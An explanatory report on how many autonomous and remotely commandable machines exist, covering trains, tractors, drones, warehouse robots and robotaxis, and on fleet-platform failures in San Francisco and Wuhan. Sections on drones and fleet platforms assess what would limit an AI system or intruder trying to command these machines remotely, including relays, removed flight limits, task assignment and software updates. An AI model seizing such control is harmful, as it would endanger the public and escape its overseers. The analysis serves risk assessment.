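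Rio Tinto's ore trains began running autonomously in early 2017 with a person still aboard, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's Largest Robot Hauls Ore Through Western Australia*. The regulator approved driverless running in May 2018, and that July a train made the first delivery with nobody aboard, travelling 280 kilometres, according to Engineering News' *Rio Tinto autonomous train makes first delivery 280 km away*. Rio Tinto finished installing the software on its locomotives that December. The programme cost $940 million.

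Rio Tinto's trains travel more than 8 million kilometres a year, or about 10,000 return journeys. Each journey takes 40 hours, so roughly 46 trains are on a journey at any one time. RailAdvent reports that AutoHaul, the company's driverless system, has 220 trains, but that must be the number of locomotives. Rio Tinto had about 200 locomotives when the rollout finished, and each train normally has two or three.

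Staff in Perth, 1,500 kilometres away, set the routes, and computers on the train and in the operations centre then drive it, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. The line has 42 public level crossings. A loaded ore train can take more than a kilometre to stop, so it usually couldn't stop in time for a stalled car first seen from the locomotive. Rio Tinto therefore put cameras at every crossing.

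People still maintain the track and trains, and they have to travel to any train that breaks down in the desert. But Rio Tinto no longer has to take drivers to and from trains mid-journey, which it says used to require almost 1.5 million kilometres of road travel a year.

No other long-distance freight railway appears to run regular trains with nobody aboard. Short mine lines ran such trains much earlier, including a coal railway in Ohio from 1968. Driverless trains also carry ore underground at the Kiruna mine in Sweden. In the United States, Parallel Systems is testing self-propelled rail wagons in Georgia.

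### Tractors and field robots

"Autonomous tractor" can mean an ordinary tractor that steers itself or a machine with no driver aboard. The numbers in the table are estimates because nobody publishes a world count of any of these machines.

| | What it does by itself | What a person does | Probable number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-steering tractor | Follows a planned line across the field | Rides along, watches the work and deals with obstacles | Over 1 million |
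| Driverless tractor | Also turns, changes speed and stops for obstacles | Brings it to the field, attaches the implement and answers alerts | Low thousands at most |
| Special field robot | Sows, weeds or sprays certain crops | Moves it between fields, refills it and clears faults | A few thousand |

A self-steering tractor uses the same corrected satellite positioning as a haul truck. A motor or hydraulic valve turns the wheels to keep the tractor within a few centimetres of its line, so it doesn't miss strips or cover them twice. The US Department of Agriculture found that 70% of large American crop farms and 52% of midsize ones used automatic steering in 2023. If those farms number about 100,000 and each has two or three self-steering machines, the United States has 200,000 to 300,000 of them. The technology is also common in Europe, Australia, Brazil and China, so the world total is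 probably above a million.

John Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, introduced a driverless tractor for tilling in 2022. In 2025 it introduced a 16-camera kit that makes other large tractors driverless. Tilling is a good first task because it needs no seed or chemicals, and a slightly crooked pass does little harm. The farmer drives the tractor to the field and starts it from a phone. If the cameras detect an obstacle, the tractor stops and alerts the farmer.

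Deere hasn't published how many it has sold, and the record of smaller makers suggests that the machines are hard to sell. The Californian company Monarch sold several hundred electric tractors designed to run without a driver. In 2025 a dealer sued it, alleging that the tractors couldn't drive themselves, and Monarch warned its staff that it might close.

Specialised machines have done better. More than 250 of GUSS's driverless orchard sprayers were in use by August 2025, and one person can supervise up to eight. The Danish company FarmDroid sells a slow, solar-powered robot that records where it sows each seed, so it can later hoe between the plants without having to recognise them.

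The IFR counted almost 20,000 agricultural robots sold in 2023, but that total includes milking robots, so it is a poor measure of field robot sales. Spraying drones are far more common than ground robots.

### Why closed sites came first

A mine owner decides who may enter the site, and can train everyone there, fit each pickup with a transmitter that shows its position, and close a road when the trucks need it. A truck that meets something unexpected can usually stop without blocking a city street, though the mine loses some production. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024) reports no injuries in moving 8.6 billion tonnes, though this is the company's own record.

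Mines also had more to gain from driverless vehicles. A large haul truck costs millions of dollars and works around the clock, so expensive sensors add little to the cost of each tonne. At remote Australian mines, companies often have to fly in drivers and house them. A farm field is private too, but a tractor may do its heaviest work for only a few weeks a year, which leaves less time to recover the cost of the equipment. Farms may also face legal obstacles, such as the California workplace rules that for decades required a person at the controls of most self-propelled farm machines.

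The site conditions that made these machines practical also make them hard to use elsewhere. The largest haul trucks are around nine metres wide and reach the mine in pieces, and an ore train can run only on track with the right signalling. Moving a driverless truck to another mine requires mapping the site and setting up the radio network and dispatch software. Before six converted Komatsu trucks could start work at an Australian gold mine in 2026, EACON had to fit them with electronic controls, test them at another location and prepare the pit. The trucks began with day shifts only, according to EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026).

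Tractors are much easier to use elsewhere because they can travel on public roads and pull or power dozens of implements. However, makers can disable some connected models remotely. Today's driverless software handles only a few of the jobs these implements do, and only in fields the farmer has already mapped. Somebody also has to change most implements by hand, so a tractor that finishes tilling can't start sowing until a person arrives.

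## Civilian and military drones

Factories in the Chinese province of Guangdong made 6.94 million civilian drones in 2024, according to a local government notice, *Service platform launched for low-altitude flights* (2025). That is more than the world's stock of industrial robots. In this section, a *drone* is an aircraft with nobody aboard, unless otherwise stated. Most civilian drones are small, with four rotors and a camera, and last about three years on average. Many military drones last a few weeks, so yearly production is a poor estimate of how many drones exist.

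### What the registers count

The United States, China and the European Union all keep drone registers, but an entry doesn't mean the same thing in each.

| Register | Entries | Date | One entry stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, commercial | 424,516 | End of 2025 | One aircraft |
| United States, recreational | 323,079 | End of 2025 | One owner |
| China, aviation regulator | nearly 3.29 million | End of 2025 | One aircraft |
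| China, aviation regulator | over 4.788 million | Mid-2026 | One aircraft |
| China, industry ministry | over 5.29 million | End of 2025 | One unit, probably entered by its maker |
| EU and four neighbouring countries | 2,508,465 | November 2025 | One operator |

The American figures come from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Compendium to FAA Aerospace Forecast 2026-2046*. The Chinese figures come from People's Daily Online's *China's registered UAVs jump 51 pct in 2025* (2026), 每日经济新闻's *民航局：上半年，实名登记无人机总数突破478.8万架* (2026) ("Registered drones pass 4.788 million in the first half of the year") and China Daily's *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-2025* (2026). The European total comes from Dronedesk's *European drone operators in numbers* (2025). Dronedesk sells drone software, but its total is consistent with the "more than two million" operators that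 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported in spring 2025.

The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gave 837,513 "total drones registered" in November 2025. This is not a count of drones, because it adds 371,334 recreational owners and 12,544 paper registrations to 453,635 commercial aircraft.

### Why a register entry is not a flying drone

European drone operators register once, in the country where they live or have their business, according to EASA's *Drone Operator Registration, Authorisations and Pilot Competency*. Nobody has counted their drones, but if the 2.5 million operators have an average of one to three each, the total is 2.5 to 7.5 million.

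American hobbyists also register as owners rather than registering each drone, so the FAA surveyed them about how many drones they fly. The 296,277 owners with at most two drones on their registration flew 2.8 on average, and the 26,802 owners with more flew 5.0. The FAA says this gives 1.59 million recreational drones, but multiplying the owners in each group by their average gives about 0.96 million. The higher figure matches another average from the survey, 4.9 drones per owner. The real number could be anywhere between the two totals.

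Owners have registered 1.07 million commercial drones in the United States since 2016. Registrations lapse after three years unless the owner renews them, and about 40% are still valid. Some drones may still fly after their registration lapses, and some registered drones do no commercial work. In the FAA's survey, 27% of commercial operators flew only for fun in 2025, and 8% didn't fly at all.

Drone registers leave out the lightest drones because of weight limits. American hobbyists needn't register a drone under 250 grams. The EU has the same limit, but the owner of a lighter drone must still register if the drone has a camera and isn't a toy. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed in June 2026 to lower the limit to 100 grams, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. This would increase registrations even if the number of drones stayed the same.

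The FAA estimates that Americans had 885,000 of these very light drones in 2025. It based the estimate on customs records, since nearly all the drones are imported, and on an average life of about three years. Imports fell from 310,000 in 2024 to 9,500 in 2025. The FAA expects the number in use to settle at around 600,000 by 2028, but with a three-year life, maintaining that number would require about 200,000 imports a year.

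The United States has about 2.3 to 2.9 million drones, counting commercial, recreational and very light drones and the 8,637 that weigh more than 25 kilograms. That is roughly three times the FAA's headline total.

China's drone register grew much faster than drone use in the first half of 2026. It gained about 1.5 million entries, a rise of 46%, while flight hours were only 8% higher than a year earlier. Enforcement probably explains much of the gap. In December 2025, police began a six-month campaign against illegal flights that pushed owners to register, according to *公安部：严打无人机“黑飞”乱象* (2026) ("Police ministry cracks down on illegal drone flights"), on the Beijing news site Qianlong. A binding registration standard took effect on 1 May 2026, as Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025) announced. Owners of existing drones have 12 months to comply,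 according to Caixin Global (2025), so the register may keep growing even if drone use does not.

### Most drones are on the ground

Chinese drones flew 45.3 million hours in 2025. An average of about 2.7 million were registered that year, which works out to about 17 hours per drone. On average, about 5,200 were in the air at once. Webull, an investor news feed that cites the regulator, reports a peak of 26,000 in 2024, a little over 1% of the drones then registered.

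American commercial drones fly only a few hours a year. In 2025, operators with more than two registered drones averaged 341 commercial flights of 24 minutes and used an average of 6.6 aircraft, which works out to about 21 hours per aircraft. Operators with one or two registered drones flew each aircraft for about 10 hours.

Idle drones give an owner who wants to put an AI system in charge a lot of spare capacity. An intruder could reach far fewer drones than are registered, because a drone on a shelf is switched off and often has its battery out.

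### Spraying crops

Spraying drones do more physical work than any other civilian kind. They fly a few metres above the crop with a tank of pesticide or fertiliser, following routes that software plans from a map of the field. The Chinese maker DJI said in 2025 that about 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. China's agriculture ministry counted 251,000 spraying drones of all makes in the country at that time. The figures overlap because many of DJI's drones are in China.

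The ministry said the drones treated 2.67 billion mu during the year, or about 178 million hectares. It counted a field again each time a drone sprayed it, so the total exceeds China's roughly 130 million hectares of cropland. Each drone treated about 700 hectares on average, which takes 50 to 70 hours of flying at a typical rate of 10 to 15 hectares an hour.

Spraying drones made up about one in nine of China's registered drones but may have flown at least half of the official total of 26 million flight hours for 2024, if that total includes all spraying drones. They also outnumber driverless tractors by at least a hundred to one.

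American farms have far fewer drones. The FAA recorded 1,432 new registrations of large spraying drones in 2024 and 592 in 2025, a drop it partly attributes to trade policy. Imports of large drones from China for all uses fell by three quarters in 2025.

### Delivering parcels

Three companies publish enough about their deliveries to compare them. The numbers are the companies' own running totals and approximate specifications.

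| | Deliveries so far | Largest load | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline (United States, Rwanda, Ghana and others) | over 2 million (January 2026) | 1.8 kg; newer model 3.6 kg | 80 km; newer model 16 km |
| Wing (United States, Australia) | over 750,000 (January 2026) | 1.1 kg; larger model 2.3 kg | 10 km |
| Meituan (China, Dubai) | over 600,000 (mid-2025) | about 2.5 kg | about 5 km |

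Zipline's older aircraft has a much longer range than the others because it has fixed wings and drops medical supplies by parachute. The newer one hovers and lowers the parcel on a line. All the deliveries in the table, made over about ten years, total roughly as many parcels as Amazon handled every five hours in 2023.

China is still adding drone delivery routes. Shenzhen had opened 310 by February 2026, including 82 in 2025, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The number of routes doesn't measure traffic, since one route may have hundreds of flights a day and another only a few.

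### Military drones: output, capacity, orders and targets

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have come to use millions of drones. Most are *FPV drones* (for "first-person view"), small craft that a pilot steers through the onboard camera and that usually make a one-way flight. Officials on both sides have reasons to exaggerate, and they often report production capacity as if it were actual production.

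| Country | Figure | Kind | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2.2 million in 2024 | Output | Ukrainian officials |
| Ukraine | about 4 million in 2025, including sea drones | Output | Independent analysts |
| Ukraine | 5–6 million in 2026 | Forecast output | Independent analysts |
| Ukraine | over 7 million in 2026 | Target | Deputy defence minister |
| Ukraine | over 8 million FPVs a year | Capacity | National Security and Defence Council |
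| Ukraine | 10 million a year | Capacity | President Zelensky |
| Ukraine | 20 million in 2026 | Capacity, if partners pay | Defence minister, October 2025 |
| Russia | 1.4 million in 2024 | Output | President Putin |
| Russia | 1.2–1.8 million a year | Output | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Russia | over 15,000 FPVs a day (5.5 million a year) | Capacity | First deputy prime minister |
| Russia | 7.3 million FPVs in 2026 | Target | Ukrainian intelligence |
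| Russia | over 36,000 long-range drones a year | Capacity | Ukraine |
| China | nearly 1 million by 2026 | Order, unconfirmed | Press reports |
| United States | about 50,000 a year in 2025 | Purchases | US Army |
| United States | at least 1 million within two to three years | Target | US Army, November 2025 |

The analysts' estimates for Ukraine come from TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'*. They are the best figures for actual output, though TechRadar doesn't name the analysts. The target of 7 million comes from RBC-Ukraine (2026), a news agency. Digi24's *15.000 de drone pe zi* ("15,000 drones a day") gives the capacity of 8 million FPVs, spread over more than 160 companies. Zelensky's figure of 10 million comes from TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones* ("Ukraine wants to produce up to 20 million drones"). The figure of 20 million,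 which depends on foreign money, comes from Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine could produce 20 million drones in 2026, says Defense Minister*.

Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, told UA.News in *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPVs in 2026 and an even larger number of bomber and interceptor drones. The total would be at least 16 million drones, which is well above even the president's figure and hard to reconcile with the figures above.

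Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline is misleading because these figures measure purchases rather than production, and deliveries rose by almost 270%, not 370%. Deliveries could grow this fast partly because the agency buys a larger share of what factories make.

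Denis Manturov, who oversees Russia's arms industry, claimed that the country was making 15,000 FPVs a day, as many as it had made in a month in 2023, according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026). TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* ("Ukraine shows huge ambition and wants to become the world's leading maker") gives a much lower estimate of Russian output, 1.2 to 1.8 million.

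Russian statistics suggest an output above that range. ZAXID.NET (2026), a Ukrainian news site citing Bloomberg, reports that Russian drone output grew by about 68% in 2025 and was 117% higher in April 2026 than in April 2025. If Putin's figure of 1.4 million drones for 2024 is right and the statistics count drones, Russia made about 2.4 million in 2025 and was on course for about 5 million in 2026. But the statistics also cover related equipment and may measure value, in which case a shift to more expensive models would also raise them.

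Long-range attack drones are a small share of the total. Ukraine estimates that Russia can make over 36,000 a year, according to a Politico article retold by vlasti.net (2026). Leaked plans could raise that by about 28,000, or 78%, by 2029 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia's secret drone math*).

China publishes no figures for military drones. According to TechRadar, China makes about 2 million drones a year, most of them civilian, but Guangdong province alone reported making more than three times that number. Even a small part of this civilian industry could make more military drones than the United States now buys. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme planned to start with 30,000 small attack drones in 2026. UA.News reported that one of the programme's orders is for 1,320 drones from a Ukrainian company.

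### Why a year's output is not a stock

Armies lose drones nearly as fast as they receive them. When supply and losses are in balance, a simple rule gives the number held:

drones held = drones received per day × average number of days before loss

An army that receives 4 million drones a year gets about 11,000 a day. If each lasts 30 days, the army has about 330,000 at any time. The FAA used the same reasoning for very light civilian drones, but with a lifespan of three years. At that lifespan, 4 million a year would build up to 12 million.

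The 30-day figure is only an illustration, and nobody publishes a true average. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, estimated in 2022 that a Ukrainian four-rotor drone survived about three flights and a fixed-wing drone about six. Attack drones typically make one flight. Drones are therefore in use for only days and spend most of their lives in transport and storage.

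Putin's figures suggest that Russia's storage time was also short. Kommersant quotes him as saying that the army received over 1.5 million drones in 2024 and sent about 4,000 FPVs a day to the front. That is about 1.46 million a year, nearly everything the army received, so the army can't have put many into reserve. The table uses two weeks to two months as a plausible range for storage time.

| Drones a year | Whose figure | Lost after 14 days | After 30 days | After 60 days |
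|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Russia, middle of the Ukrainian estimate | 58,000 | 123,000 | 247,000 |
| 4 million | Ukraine, output in 2025 | 153,000 | 329,000 | 658,000 |
| 5.5 million | Ukraine, middle of the 2026 forecast; Russia, claimed FPV capacity | 211,000 | 452,000 | 904,000 |
| 10 million | Ukraine, claimed capacity | 384,000 | 822,000 | 1,644,000 |

By this estimate, Ukraine probably had between 200,000 and 900,000 drones at any moment in 2026. Russia's number is even less certain, because estimates of its output differ by a factor of four. If output grows by 50% a year, the stock at the end of a year is about a fifth larger than the yearly average implies.

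The rule also means that an army's stock of drones would grow quickly in a ceasefire. If losses stopped and factories kept making 5.5 million drones a year, the army would have more than 5 million within twelve months, though the drones' batteries would age and their radios would become outdated.

### How much drones do by themselves

Nearly every drone keeps itself level automatically, but drones differ in who or what decides where they fly. No army or regulator publishes how many drones fall into each group, so the shares here are estimates.

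| Level of autonomy | What the drone does | What a person does | Share of drones in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | Stays level and responds to the controls | Steers throughout, usually by video | Most hobby drones; probably over 90% of military drones |
| Automatic flight between points | Follows a stored route by satellite positioning or other sensors | Sets the route and handles problems | Nearly all spraying, delivery and long-range attack drones |
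| Automatic final guidance | Follows a chosen object in its camera image over the last stretch | Flies it there and chooses the object | About 1% of Ukraine's 2025 output, probably more since |
| Coordinated groups | Share out tasks or positions among themselves | Sets the task and supervises | Well under 1% |

The first row describes how people usually fly camera drones, but many can also follow a stored route. Switching one of these from piloted to automatic flight may take only an app.

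The share for automatic final guidance is a minimum because it is based on one large contract, and other suppliers also sold such systems. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, equal to 0.8% of the 4 million drones made in 2025. Final guidance lets a drone finish its flight after jamming has cut the radio link, but it doesn't find the way to the area or decide what to look for.

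Coordinated groups of drones are still rare in war. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in combat more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Britain's agreement with Ukraine to share battlefield data, which the Kyiv Independent mentions, is meant to help develop such groups.

Civilian light shows use far more drones at once. Spain has authorised operations with up to 1,000, according to Unmanned Airspace, and Chinese shows have exceeded 10,000. But each drone in a typical show follows a path that a computer calculated beforehand. The drones don't divide up a task or adapt to one another, so a show is closer to many separate automatic flights between points.

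### How many people a flight needs

An ordinary camera flight needs one pilot. The United States has 1.16 licensed remote pilots for every registered commercial drone, and the FAA expects that ratio to hold until 2030. Few of those pilots fly drones full-time, since each drone flies 10 to 20 hours a year.

Military flights need more people. An FPV drone crew typically has three or four members: a pilot, a navigator who watches the map and other video feeds, and one or two people who prepare the drone and attach its payload. Another crew often flies a reconnaissance drone to find targets and check results. The Wall Street Journal reported that three people using Swarmer's software could run a group of three drones, which would otherwise take nine people.

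| Flight | People on duty | Drones they fly at once |
|---|---|---|
| Filming or inspection | 1, sometimes with an observer | 1 |
| Spraying | 2: a pilot and someone who refills tanks and changes batteries | 1, up to 3 with special permission |
| Delivery | 1 supervisor for many drones, plus people who load them | Many |
| FPV attack | 3–4, without the reconnaissance crew | 1 |
| Coordinated military group | 3 | usually 3 |

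AI could do much of the piloting and navigation, but people would still have to fill spray tanks and attach payloads. An FPV crew of four might therefore shrink to two, and perhaps to one person for several drones.

### Ground and sea drones

Ground drones are small tracked or wheeled vehicles that carry supplies to the front, bring back wounded soldiers, or lay and clear mines. Ukraine's defence ministry aimed to supply 15,000 in 2025, equal to less than 0.4% of the year's drone output. Mud, ditches and rubble easily stop ground drones, and their radio link is worse than an aircraft's because the antenna is close to the ground.

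Sea drones are unmanned boats. Most have satellite links, so they can travel hundreds of kilometres from their operators. Ukraine has used them to attack Russian warships and to patrol. Nobody publishes a reliable count. The analysts' total of 4 million includes them, but they cost far more than FPVs, so there must be far fewer of them.

### What limits a distant controller

A drone's radio usually links it to a control station nearby. Small drones typically lose contact after 10 to 20 kilometres, and much sooner when hills or buildings block the signal. Serhii Boiev, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, said that the zone Ukraine's drones can strike is up to 20 kilometres deep and that the next goal is 100 kilometres. To control a drone from another country, an AI system would need a relay, such as a mobile network, a satellite link or a control station with an internet connection. Delivery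 drones normally have such a relay, and some camera drones connect to their makers' cloud services through the pilot's phone or an automated dock.

Jamming blocks a drone's control or positioning signal with radio noise. RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front and the pilot's skill, and jamming was a major cause. Some military drones avoid jamming by receiving commands through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them. The cable connects the drone to a single control station, so a distant controller would have to take over that station first.

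For many tasks, batteries limit drones more than radio does. The average commercial drone flight in the United States lasts 24 minutes. A spraying drone with a full tank flies for about ten minutes before someone has to refill it and change the battery. An automated dock can recharge a camera drone without human help, but few drones have one.

Soldiers also fit and arm a military drone's payload by hand, usually shortly before take-off. Someone who took over a stored drone's control software would therefore have an unarmed aircraft with a flat or missing battery. Drones in flight are more exposed to such a takeover, but they are a small fraction of an army's stock.

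Civilian drones face legal restrictions, and software enforces some of them. In China, according to Sixth Tone, a new drone must not take off if its identification system fails, and must hover, return or land if the system fails in flight. The European Commission wants software to eventually block drones from no-fly zones, according to an AFP article carried by SpaceWar. But in January 2025, DJI replaced most of its automatic no-fly zones in the United States with warnings.

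Other rules require operators to get permission. DroneXL reports that the FAA processed 688,716 requests to fly in controlled airspace from January to November 2025, 9.2% more than a year earlier. In Europe, operators generally need a special authorisation, or have to follow a standard procedure, to fly a drone out of sight, which most useful work by a distant AI would involve. Only 4,226 of these authorisations were active in November 2025, compared with 2.5 million registered operators.

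Software blocks don't always work. Chinese police listed the illegal removal of flight limits among the offences in their six-month campaign, so ordinary owners had already removed them.

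## Fleet platforms that command many machines at once

A *fleet platform* is central software that assigns tasks, sends updates or gives commands to many machines. A drone maker, for example, can use one to change the flight limits on millions of drones. An AI system in charge of such a platform would not need a separate connection to each machine.

### What each layer of command can do

A command passes through several layers of software before a machine moves. In an Amazon warehouse, central software assigns a robot to take a specific shelf to a specific work station. Traffic software controls when the robot may use each stretch of floor, and the robot's own controller drives the motors. A robotaxi company sends each car an address, and the car's own software does the driving.

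| Layer | What the centre sends | Can it start a new movement? |
|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | A job or a destination | Yes, if the machine can already do the job |
| Traffic control | Permission to use a stretch of floor, road or track | No, but it can delay or reroute a trip |
| Software update | A new program | Yes, by changing how the machine responds to later commands |
| Remote assistance | An answer or a suggested path | Only in small ways, such as a detour, which the machine can refuse |
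| Emergency stop or remote lock | An order to stop, or not to start | No |

Assigning tasks is the quickest way to get many machines moving, but it works only for jobs they can already do. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) lists a drive unit's possible actions as moving forward, turning, loading or unloading, and waiting. Someone who took over the task software could send shelves to the wrong stations or jam the aisles, but couldn't make a drive unit pack a box.

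An update can go further because it replaces the program that interprets the tasks. For example, it could let a car accept live steering commands that it used to ignore. Updates are slower because machines usually install them while parked or charging. Updates also can't add hardware such as an arm or a camera.

An emergency stop only halts movement. That is safe for a robot arm behind a fence, but a car stopped in the fast lane is a hazard, and a flying drone has to land before it can stop safely.

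### DeepFleet, an AI model for warehouse traffic

In mid-2025, Amazon announced its millionth robot and DeepFleet, a model that it said would coordinate robots across its warehouses and improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. If the robots did nothing but travel, 10% shorter trips would let them make 11% more of them, equivalent to adding 110,000 robots to a fleet of a million. The real gain would be smaller because robots also wait at work stations and recharge.

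The paper that Amazon Robotics published in August 2025 doesn't report this gain. It describes four models trained on records of past robot movements to predict what the robots will do next. The researchers tested them on seven warehouse floors left out of the training data, comparing each model's predictions for the next 60 seconds with what the robots did.

| What the model takes into account | Size (million parameters) | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion |
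|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot and its nearest neighbours | 97 | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Each robot and the whole floor | 840 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| The floor as an image | 900 | 25.0 m | 187% |
| The floor as a network of linked points | 13 | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

Congestion here is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way:

congestion = (actual travel time − travel time on an empty floor) ÷ actual travel time

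If robots actually lost 20% of their time, an error of 3.4% would put the prediction at about 19.3% or 20.7%. The best model therefore predicts how bad jams will be well, but its position error of nearly nine metres makes it far too imprecise to steer a robot over a minute.

The models imitate how Amazon's existing software moves the fleet, so their forecasts speed up robots only if planning software uses them, for example to send robots around a jam before it forms. *DeepFleet* lists congestion forecasting, rerouting and rescheduling as intended uses and says that Amazon was still developing such applications. Under the formula, the 10% claim also requires that the robots previously lost at least 10% of their travel time to jams or needlessly long routes. That is plausible on a crowded floor, but nobody outside Amazon seems to have checked it.

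### How many machines one company can reach

No source compares the reach of the largest platforms, so the table combines company figures with rough estimates.

| Platform | Machines within reach | What the company can normally make them do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, warehouse robots | Up to 1 million | Carry shelves, carts or parcels inside a building |
| Waymo, robotaxis | 4,000–4,500 | Drive anywhere in their service area |
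| Tesla, cars | Up to 8.9 million | Install updates, lock or unlock |
| DJI, drones | Perhaps 6–11 million | Install updates and flight limits, when the owner connects them |
| The largest home-robot maker | Perhaps 12 million | Start, stop and move around one home |

Tesla's figure is the sum of its reported deliveries up to the end of 2025, so it includes scrapped cars. The DJI estimate assumes the company made 70% of the roughly 8 to 16 million civilian drones in China, the United States and Europe. The home robot estimate assumes one maker supplied a fifth of the 59 million consumer robots sold in 2024 and 2025. Not all of these robots connect to a server.

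Amazon's figure of one million robots may also be too high. *DeepFleet*, which appeared two months after the millionth robot, says the company had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of robots in its warehouses. The paper may count only mobile robots, or the million may include scrapped ones.

The companies with the most machines generally have the least control over them. Tesla can reach about 2,000 times as many cars as Waymo, but it has no routine way to send a customer's car across town. DJI can't reach most of its drones at any given moment, because they are switched off.

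Command is most concentrated in robotaxis. Waymo, Pony.ai, WeRide, Baidu and Tesla have all but about 330 of the 12,300 to 13,900 robotaxis in the latest company totals. Command of factory robot arms is the most dispersed, because each plant assigns work through its own line controllers. Probably no company could give even 1% of the world's 5 million industrial robots a new task at once.

A company's robots may not all depend on the same program. *DeepFleet* describes robots as coordinated separately on each warehouse floor, so a fault in one floor's task software would probably stop a few thousand robots at most, though a bad update could affect many more.

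### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars asked at once that requests queued up, and cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

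Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure must include repeat stoppages by the same cars, because Waymo had only a little over 1,200 in the city nine months later.

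If the stoppages all happened within eight hours, they averaged about 200 an hour in one city. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars needed help about 73 times an hour across all of California, with a larger fleet.

People had to move at least 63 cars by hand. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard when each car requests help independently.

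Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure". Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) mentions that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, which may have left some cars unable to reach an assistant, but Waymo blamed only the queue.

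Waymo paused the service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. In March 2026 it told a city hearing that it could now alert the whole fleet to an outage, so cars would no longer need to send a request at every junction where the traffic lights were out. This should prevent the same queue, but a mistaken alert would also affect many cars at once.

The company refused to tell the hearing how many remote assistants it had per car, though it had told a US senator the month before that about 70 were on duty at a time. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows remote assistance needs regulation.

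### Wuhan, March 2026

Three months later, Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, although there was no power cut. The police began to receive reports at about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Cars stood on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing.

At least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, according to a traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu had over 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so about a tenth of them stopped if the officer's minimum is close to the true number. The share may well be higher, because the police would have heard mainly about cars that blocked traffic.

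Nobody was hurt. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. One passenger said calls from the emergency button cut off every time and that customer service answered only after more than 20 calls, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) ("Baidu's Apollo Go reportedly resumes service in Wuhan").

The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause, and iFeng calls it a fault in the cloud system. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) ("Users find that Apollo Go cars are available in parts of Wuhan"). The article cites an industry insider who thinks the cars' safety self-checks stopped them by design. If so, a hundred cars blocked whole roads because they all at once followed a rule that makes sense for one car that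 detects a problem.

Baidu suspended all its rides in Wuhan the next day. In April, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026), so one company's fault also delayed its competitors' expansion. The authorities were issuing permits again by late July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* ["China allows robotaxis on the road again"], 2026). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* says this applied to some cities.

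Baidu's cars returned to three outer districts of Wuhan in early August. FintecDaily reports that users in one district got rides, while those in another waited a long time and found no car. The investigation and the regulators' caution probably explain more of the four-month gap than the repair does.

### Locked harvesters and exposed home robots

In the best-known case of remote disabling, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, in spring 2022. According to a CNN report carried by CTV News, some went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where satellite positioning last showed them in a village. A local contact said the thieves couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked the machines remotely.

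The report is based largely on that one unnamed person's account and omits how many machines were locked and who locked them. The machines may not have stayed locked, since the thieves had reportedly found consultants to help them bypass the lock.

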